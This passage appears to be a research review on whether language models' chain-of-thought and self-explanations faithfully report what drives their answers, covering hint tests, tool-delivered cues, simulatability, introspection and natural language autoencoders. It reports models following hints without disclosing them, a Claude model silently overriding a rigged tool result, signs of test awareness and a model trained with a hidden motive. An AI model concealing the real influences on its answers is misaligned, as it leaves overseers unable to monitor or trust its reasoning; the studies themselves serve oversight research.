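Anthropic's documentation for several of its 2025 models said that the models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be informative. A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment tested thirty models, ten of them versions of Claude, and found that this was an overstatement. Every model still followed some hints. Newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones, but still much more often than the documentation implied. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaked grading code was by far the most effective wrong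 hint, while a user's opinion had almost no effect.

The replication did not reproduce the R1 results. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, for unknown reasons, and disclosed them much more often. The choice of judge model probably explains part of the difference in disclosure, because on the same transcripts the older Claude 3 Opus gave a disclosure rate close to the original 39% and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one.

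One of the texts they disagreed about concerns a competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. R1 repeatedly concluded that doctors should respect her refusal, but it also kept returning to leaked code that marked a different option as correct. It considered going along with the code, decided against it, and then gave the code's answer anyway. Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because R1 had mentioned the code and switched to its answer, while Claude 3 Opus did not because R1 had argued against relying on the code. Neither judge clearly made a mistake.

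All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a larger difference on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in less than 2%. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often after a helpful hint, which suggests the hint affected its reasoning even when R1 didn't mention it.

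Part of this gap may come from the design of the test. A right hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong at first, and a model that tries again sometimes gets it right without a hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on about 15% of the questions it had previously missed, and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 31%. Suppose 30 answers change to the right option after a hint, and 15 of them would have changed anyway. A model that acknowledges the hint every time it uses it would score only 50%. Chen and colleagues' correction doesn't remove this error, because it assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options, whereas these are concentrated on the right one.

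To reduce the problem, the replication dropped every question that a model solved in any of five attempts without a hint, about 41% of the data. The median gap shrank to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap. A separate check that counted any mention of the hint as disclosure found a gap of 21 points. The difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain because most models had few missed questions to test. One possible explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working and so gives it more to discuss than a right hint does.

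For many of these models, the judge saw only a summary of the chain of thought, because OpenAI, Google and, for its recent models, Anthropic don't release the full text. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely disclosed them, but the summariser may have left out some disclosures. Scores based on summaries are therefore not comparable with those of open models, whose full reasoning is available.

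### Clues that arrive through tools

Models that work as agents also read emails, files and search results, so a clue can come from outside the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test of whether the source of a clue matters. The test's questions have no single right answer. In one, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn whether the user is liberal or conservative. The clue appears in the same words in either the user's message or a tool's output. It either states the user's preference or leaves the model to infer it from material such as emails, notes or browsing history.

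Gema and colleagues counted a text as disclosing only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than mentioning the clue. They also measured how often answers followed a preference without any such statement:

$$U = C\,(1-V),$$

where $C$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ the share of those answers whose chain of thought records the decision. If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record it, $U$ is 0.2. This measure is useful because a model that seldom discloses may also seldom follow the clue.

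All fifteen open-weight models disclosed less when the clue came from a tool. The difference in $V$ ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1 32B. But OLMo rarely followed clues from tools, so the differences in $U$ were smaller, from 3 to 21 points. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Failure to understand the clue doesn't fully explain this, because all eleven models that took a separate reading test identified the preference more than 80% of the time.

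Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the difference in $U$ between clues from users and clues from tools in seven models and widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the difference narrowed mostly because the models disclosed users' clues less often. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

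Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts of eight models and rate how far each answer catered to a preference. Its ratings separated tailored from untailored answers with a score of 0.71 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including the chain of thought raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for clues from users, and had no detectable effect for clues from tools. With a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, including it raised the score slightly in both cases.

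The experiment does not show why the source matters. The researchers wrote the tool call, so the models were continuing from an action they had not chosen. Training may also have taught models to report on users and tools in different ways. Adapting an answer to a stated preference takes little reasoning, so the models could probably do it without using their chain of thought.

### What a failed test proves

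Zaman and Srivastava argue that omission is not the same as falsehood. To support this, they ran a hint test on three small models and examined the texts that failed, at least 80% of the total. They replaced each failed text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and about 60% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint.

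In another test, they trained the model to forget one written step and checked whether it answered differently without a chain of thought. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the failed texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, with more texts passing the dots test and fewer passing the forgetting test, so these methods disagree with each other as well as with hint tests.

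They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the chain of thought that the model wrote for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. If $P$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{direct}=P(x_h,c)-P(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=P(x,c_h)-P(x,c).$$

Suppose the probability is 0.1 with neither change, 0.3 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.5 when only the text comes from the hinted run. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.4, so the text raises the probability more than the hint itself does. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. For metadata that stated the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

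This is good evidence that these texts often affect the model's answer, but not that they explain it well. In one example, the hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. A bad argument like this can push the model towards the hinted answer, and so count as an indirect effect, without showing the reader why the model made the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model may disclose a hint in some attempts and not in others. Their *faithful@k*, which works like pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ texts credits the hint, counting only attempts that gave the hinted answer. With the professor hint, it reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma at 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata, or with black squares marking the suggested answer, more samples made little difference.

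They take this as a sign that many single texts are incomplete. It shows that Gemma can disclose the professor's influence. But a model that discloses a hint in one attempt out of ten would score about 81% over 16 attempts ($1-0.9^{16}$), and a user normally sees only one attempt. They also argue that random disclosure would have made the scores for all hints grow in similar ways. This argument is weaker than it seems, because even random disclosure would give a nearly flat line for a hint that the model almost never discloses.

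Their judge was also unreliable. Human readers agreed on 36% of the texts it marked as crediting the hint, and it caught only 31% of the texts that the readers marked. Some of the "unfaithful" texts that passed other tests may therefore have disclosed the hint. But when Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, the results barely changed.

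A failed hint test can mean that the answer changed by chance, that the model solved the problem itself, that the judge was strict or wrong, or that the explanation left out a real influence on the answer. Only some of these failures involve a false explanation, such as an invented argument for the hinted answer.

### Which findings survive a change of judge

All three of Young's methods show that models sometimes follow hints without disclosing them. Even the most generous method gave no credit for disclosure in 1,791 of the 10,276 cases. Some of the highest and lowest rankings were also stable: Seed-1.6-Flash came last under all three methods, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was always first or second.

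FACE-Eval's main results also held when Gema and colleagues rescored every transcript with GPT-5.6-Luna instead of their usual judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The new judge found more disclosure in every model, and some rankings changed, but models still disclosed less when clues came from tools or required inference. But both judges followed the same written instructions, so an error in those instructions would affect both.

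There is fairly good evidence that models disclose wrong hints more often than right ones. The result held whether the judge required a mention of the hint or actual reliance on it, and Cornish and Rogers found it separately in R1.

R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, and either 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the method. These numbers don't show that R1 began disclosing more, or that open models disclose more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The rankings in the middle of the table are also unreliable. Young's conclusion that models are least likely to disclose social pressure is unreliable too, because the professor hint had the second-lowest rate under the Sonnet method and the highest under the other two.

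Comparisons within one study are safer because the judge stays the same, but they can still mislead if the texts it judges change. In FACE-Eval, the GPT-OSS models disclosed more when they reasoned for longer. Gema and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become more open or had written more text in which the judge could find a disclosure.

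## Whether explanations predict behaviour, and whether models can report their own workings

A hint test covers only one planted influence and reveals nothing about a model that ignores the hint. Researchers can instead measure *simulatability*, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs.

### Predicting the next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured simulatability for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model read short profiles, chose between two answers (such as whether a patient had heart disease, or whether an employee would soon leave) and explained its choice. Another model, the predictor, saw the profile, the answer and a second real profile that differed in at most two details. The predictor then guessed the first model's answer for the second profile,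 once without the explanation and once with it. If two patients differ only in age and the model's diagnosis changes, an explanation that mentions age should help the predictor. The study used 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is usually right has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

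$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.2% of the time without explanations and 81.4% with them. They gained 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, so the normalised gain is 35.6%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with plain gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Size mattered mainly among small models. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose steadily from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion, but Gemma 3 4B scored highest overall, and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%) did worse than the lighter Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). A smaller analysis of Olmo 3's training stages suggests that explanations may become more predictive during post-training, which is some evidence against the idea that such training makes them worse.

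The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

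Part of the gain has little to do with self-knowledge. Without an explanation, predictors too often expected the answer to change. Among cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly expected a change in 35.4% without explanations and 18.2% with them. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have a similar effect. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. Across the five families, a model's own explanations beat the replacements by between 1.7 and 4.3 points.

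That advantage is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues attribute it to privileged self-knowledge. A more modest reading is that it comes from learned associations. A model that has learned to associate chest pain with heart disease will tend both to diagnose by chest pain and to write about it, even if its explanations don't draw on the computation behind a particular diagnosis. Another model has learned slightly different associations, so its explanations match the first model's diagnoses slightly less well.

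### Why a wrong account can predict well

Suppose an observer reads Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1, and has to predict its answer to 47 + 38. The school method gives 85, and so does Haiku's own method, which combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. The observer will be right about every sum that Haiku gets right, although nobody has found a carry in Haiku's activations. Simulatability cannot distinguish two methods when they give the same answers. These two differ only where Haiku makes a mistake or where someone interferes with its activations.

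An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict behaviour. For example, a list of the 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B relies on when it adds would not help most observers predict its answers. Simulatability measures something users need, and a low score is a reason to distrust an explanation, but a high score doesn't establish that the explanation describes the mechanism.

### Training models to describe their own activations

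Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about a model's internal mechanisms. They used existing interpretability methods to produce answers about a *target* model, then fine-tuned an *explainer* model on tens of thousands of those answers and tested it on new questions.

One kind of question concerned features, which here are directions in the activations. For each feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers had a short reference description, such as "city names". They trained the explainer to write this description when given the feature in place of the numbers that normally represent a word, then tested it on 1,550 features it had not seen. They also tested it on complete activations. These have no reference descriptions, so the researchers measured how well each of the explainer's descriptions predicted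 where in a text the activation's pattern would appear.

| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match to reference descriptions (out of 100) | Prediction from descriptions of complete activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
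| Llama 3.1 8B without this training (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Other questions were about interventions. For example, when Qwen3 8B completes "Paris is the capital of", researchers can replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes to Italy. After training, Qwen correctly predicted the exact outcome of such replacements in itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict the same outcomes in Qwen, and 5.0% for Qwen without the training.

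In the last task, Qwen saw a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B" and had to predict how its answer would change if the hint were removed. Before training, it was exactly right 8.9% of the time and almost always predicted that removing the hint would make no difference, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that it did in about half of them. After training, it was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama. Qwen's errors before training resemble the failures in hint tests, and its improvement suggests that models can learn to report such influences with fairly little help.

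Li and colleagues use the term *privileged access* for their finding that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The term does not imply awareness. It is also slightly loose, because training changes the explainer but not the target, so a fine-tuned copy of Qwen describes the original Qwen. The advantage is still useful in practice, because reference descriptions are expensive to produce. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores at describing its own features and activations.

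### Does the advantage amount to introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this advantage follows from the architecture. A model already computes with its own kind of activations, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. A model can therefore succeed at describing its own activations without any special ability to introspect.

The feature results support the objection. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so this "privileged" access is not self-knowledge in any ordinary sense. Aligning the 70-billion-parameter model's activations with the target's beforehand nearly tripled its score on complete activations. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between the activations of explainer and target predicts how good the descriptions are.

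The objection fits the hint task less well, because there the explainer receives only text and has no activations from another model to translate. Qwen still beat Llama by 25 points. However, Qwen could have done this by working out what it would answer without the hint and reporting that. Singh and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour. A model that simulates itself does have an advantage over other models, but it gets this by rerunning the computation that answers the question.

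They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and it must come from a *second-order* representation, one about another internal state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain total passes a threshold could be very accurate without meeting the second condition. Nobody calls classifying the sentiment of a review introspection, though it also depends on internal states.

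Singh and colleagues checked earlier experiments against both conditions. In one set, researchers had derived labels from a model's activations, and the model learned to predict them from examples in its prompt. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model, so the task did not require access to activations. In another set, Anthropic researchers added the activations for a concept to Claude models, which sometimes reported an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials, though they almost never did in ordinary ones. When also offered the choice "the prompt was manipulated", Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose that nothing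 had happened. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

This is a good argument against drawing strong conclusions from the earlier successes, but, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that models cannot introspect. They also left out models trained for the task. One such model, a version of Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms.

In their view, the most carefully controlled positive result comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes of an option, such as a condo. The models learned from examples of choices and never saw the weights. When the models were asked in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighed each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights driving their choices at 0.54 and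 0.50, respectively. Training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice not covered by that training, which is within the range that Morris and colleagues found for people. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, since versions without the fine-tuning gave reports unrelated to them. But the models may have recalled a fact about their preferences stored during fine-tuning, without observing any decision.

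*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions: it is accurate, it depends causally on the state it describes, it does not rely on odd text the model has already written, and it comes from a representation of the state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. The researchers altered activations at known positions, so they knew the correct report in every trial. They found internal components that influence whether the model reports an alteration and which position it names, which is evidence of a causal link between the state and the report. Accuracy and that causal link are the conditions that matter for judging whether an explanation is faithful. For example, an explanation of why a model rejected a loan is just as useful to an auditor if the model translated its activations directly into words.

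### Reports that follow the wording of a tool

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested models' reports about their own condition rather than their reasons. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. With each action, the models rated how aversive their current state was, from 1 to 7. They could also call a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to neutral, but it had no effect on the task.

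After a model used the tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool merely presented as a system status check had a smaller effect. The first tool's description alone, without the reassuring message the tool returned, produced a drop of 1.29 points. Two of the four models still showed the effect when told to ignore such wording. Some of the drop might have happened anyway if models used the tool when their ratings were at a peak, but ratings also stayed lower over the whole session than in runs with the status tool.

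This experiment kept the task fixed, but changing a tool's description also changes the activations, because the description is part of the text that the model reads. A lower rating could accurately report that change, as Szeider accepts. Whether or not it does, the ratings are poor evidence of how the work is going, but the experiment can't establish that they misreport what is happening inside the model. A test of that would need to hold the relevant activations fixed, or change them by a known amount, as the injection experiments do.

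### Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained a model's explanations by testing whether inserted words changed its answers. In their example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The model earns a reward of 1 when its explanation follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't.

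To score a whole set of questions, they used the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose the inserted word changes 50 answers out of 100, and the model mentions it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is then

$$\frac{40\times 40-10\times 10}{\sqrt{50\times 50\times 50\times 50}}=0.6.$$

A model that mentions every inserted word, or none, gets no credit. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B scored near zero at first. After reinforcement learning, they scored up to 0.664, and up to 0.691 on a set of questions from outside the training data.

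Models trained by supervised fine-tuning to answer "did this word change your decision?" predicted the word's influence with a correlation above 0.66, but they still struggled to mention influential words when asked to explain their decisions. A model can thus report an influence when asked about it directly yet omit it from its explanations, so training meant to make explanations disclose these influences has to reward that disclosure.

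The gains were narrower for new kinds of influence. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama improved somewhat at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not help it disclose the influence of inserted words. Qwen did not improve in either direction. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models gamed the reward by copying the question or writing less. Still, the reward covers only whether a word mattered, so an explanation that names "secretly" but gives a false account of how it led to the answer gets the same reward as one that gives a true account.

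### Turning an activation into text and back

All these training methods need something to check a report against, such as a reference description or a changed answer. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does without. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models at Anthropic. An NLA works in four steps:

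1. The model under study reads some text, and researchers take its activations $h$ at one token in one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbalizer*, a modified copy of the model, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The *reconstructor*, another modified copy, reads only those passages and produces its own version of the activations, $\hat h$.
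4. Training adjusts both copies to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

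This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the passages turned into garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed, from the original text, what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to that style. Human graders have no role in the main training, so it does not directly reward the verbalizer for writing what people would believe. But the verbalizer starts from another model's idea of a plausible account, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

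### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false sentence

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score tests whether a text *identifies* an activation, which a false text can do. For example, the verbalizer might always write "about to carry a 1 to make 95" for activations that represent a sum near 92 ending in 5. The reconstructor, which trains alongside the verbalizer, would learn which activations go with that sentence and reconstruct them extremely well, even though the sentence is wrong about the carry.

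The paper's own checks partly support this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the passages' ordinary meaning rather than in a code hidden in the exact wording. These checks don't show whether the passages are true, because translation preserves false claims as well as true ones.

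They also checked the verbalizer's claims about the text the model had been reading, which anyone can verify. A substantial share of these claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. This is the clearest evidence that better reconstructions don't make the claims more accurate. The errors were seldom random. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

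None of this covers claims about what the model is thinking, because there is no original text to check them against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises reading the passages for themes and confirming them by other methods.

In one case, the researchers checked the NLA's passages against an attribution graph. They had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's passages suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The attribution graph confirmed this, with features for "ends in 91" already active while the model read the problem. The graph also showed that the model had drawn on the tool's result, though less strongly.

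Editing the passages provides causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the passage to a mouse, reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model. About half of the time, the line then ended with "mouse" or "house". In another test, a formula in the prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the passage made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the passage captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the result is also consistent with something weaker, because the edit may act on the model like an extra line in the prompt. (The setup was fragile too, and did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.)

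The two papers differ in the same way over whether models know they are being tested. According to Anthropic, NLA passages indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. The passages therefore reflect some difference between tests and real use, but it is unclear whether that difference is a belief about being tested or just a reaction to artificial-looking prompts.

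NLAs are still useful. In one exercise, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. But each passage describes a single point in the network, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that NLAs can't yet reveal the algorithms a model implements. For example, an NLA applied to 36 + 59 might produce "a number in the nineties, ending in 5", but it couldn't show how the model got there.

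### A test on addition

Addition would allow a direct test of a model's report, because researchers already know a good deal about how some models do it:

1. Choose such a model and ask how it adds, in enough detail to yield predictions.
2. Work out what its account predicts for interventions on sums that played no part in tracing the mechanism or in training the model to explain itself.
3. Carry out the interventions and count how often the predictions come true.
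4. Do the same with an account from a different model, and with one from an observer who has seen only the first model's answers.

To test Haiku's report, an intervention must be one for which the two accounts predict different answers. Haiku's answer of 98 after researchers suppressed "ends in 6" doesn't distinguish between them, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. Suppose instead that researchers made the last-digit path treat 38 as ending in 1 in the sum 38 + 44, so that the ones added up to 5. The school method would no longer carry, and would give 75. Haiku's method would keep its size estimate near the true sum, 82, and give 85, the closest number ending in 5. If Haiku said that it carries and then answered 85, its report would be wrong about the mechanism, however well it predicts ordinary sums.

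A model's report of how it computes should also change when the mechanism changes. A model that describes carrying digits because textbooks explain addition that way will give the same account after someone retrains it to add differently.

No published study appears to have run this whole test. Li and colleagues checked trained reports against interventions on unseen examples, but for single facts such as capitals, not for a method with several steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares carries that Olmo 3 wrote down with carries inside the network. Classifiers could read carries from the activations about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training, but swapping those carries rarely produced the predicted answer. On 64 pairs of sums, the better of two swapping methods did so in 1.6% of cases for the fine-tuned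 version and 12.5% for the final one. The written carries had more effect. Preventing the model from attending to them changed its later predictions, and more so after preference training and reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone. However, these written carries were steps in a chain of thought, and the model was not asked afterwards how it had added.

Failed swaps like these neither confirm nor refute a model's report that it carried a digit. The number circles in Llama 3.1 8B are a better place to start, because Feucht and colleagues have already changed the model's answers by shifting its position on them. Li and colleagues also trained this model, among others, to describe its own features and predict the effects of interventions on itself. A researcher could repeat that training without arithmetic, then ask the trained model what would happen to its answer to an addition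 problem if its position on the circle of 10 were shifted.

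## Two views of alignment training: correct methods are lost, or they survive

A model can describe only the methods it still has, and people disagree about whether alignment training removes correct but unfamiliar ones.

### Why a correct method might be lost

Recall the geometry problem with two correct solutions, a familiar construction and a page of unusual algebra. Raters who can follow only the construction will prefer it, and some will mark the algebra as wrong because they can't check it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a formula for the model that preference training aims at:

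$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ to a given question before and after this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": the results are scaled so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

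Suppose the model used the algebra in one solution out of ten and the construction in the other nine, and raters prefer the construction 95% of the time. Under the standard model of such choices, the construction's reward is higher by $\ln 19$. With $\beta=1$, the odds of the algebra fall by a factor of 19, and its share drops from 10% to about 0.6%. A researcher who samples 100 solutions still has a 44% chance of seeing it at least once. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the odds fall by a factor of $19^{10}$, and the algebra appears about once in 55 trillion solutions.

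The formula never reduces a method's probability to zero, so it only makes methods rarer. But with a small $\beta$, the algebra would be too rare for anyone to find by sampling. Developers usually stop training well before a model reaches this optimum, so the formula shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but not how much a real model loses.

Losing strange methods matters only if some of them are worth keeping. Shipilov (2023) argued that models probably learn patterns in text that people can't see, and that these could lead to right answers through text that looks like nonsense. He asked whether models could still produce such "alien" chains of thought despite RLHF. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests looking for useful unfamiliar concepts in mathematics and physics. People have repeatedly replaced their own concepts in these fields with more useful ones,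 and an advanced AI might go further, though it probably can't improve much on the human concept of a dog.

DeepSeek had a similar reason for leaving human examples out of R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. The developers rewarded a base model only for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), imitating human reasoning caps a model's performance and prevents it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". If this hypothesis about fine-tuning on human examples is right, rewarding reasoning that people like should have a similar effect.

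### The precedent of AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success of training without human examples comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, a larger version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same learning method but had started from human games.

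Master also relied on some hand-designed features, so that match doesn't isolate the effect of human games. A cleaner comparison trained two copies of the same network design, one on human games and one through self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught copy played better and overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard opening sequences that people use, but later it more often played some that people didn't use. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that beginners learn early.

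This is strong evidence that imitating people can hold a system back, at least in Go, where the rules decide who has won and a program can play millions of games against itself. Most questions people ask a language model have no comparable rules for checking the answer. R1-Zero also started with what its base model had learned from human text.

### A parallel in image classifiers

Researchers have measured something close to the predicted loss in image classifiers. Tiny changes to a photo of a dog can make a classifier call it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made such changes to a whole training set and gave each picture the label that the changes pointed to, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photos. It got 63.3% right on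 CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher version, the visible content always pointed to one particular wrong category, and the classifier still got 43.7%. The changes that people couldn't see therefore carried real information about the categories.

Developers can train a classifier to resist such changes, which stops it from relying on these fragile patterns. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple case in which this must cost accuracy. Each example has one sturdy clue, which is right with probability $p$, and many weak clues that are reliable only in combination. An attacker can shift every weak clue slightly. They proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

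$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

If the sturdy clue is right 95% of the time, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary examples right can get no more than 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the sturdy clue gets 95% right in both conditions, so it resists the attack but loses four percentage points of accuracy on ordinary examples. Madry, Makelov and colleagues had reported a similar drop in real classifiers, from 95.2% to 87.3% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Tsipras and colleagues also found that the patterns a resistant classifier relies on look more meaningful to people, which makes the parallel closer.

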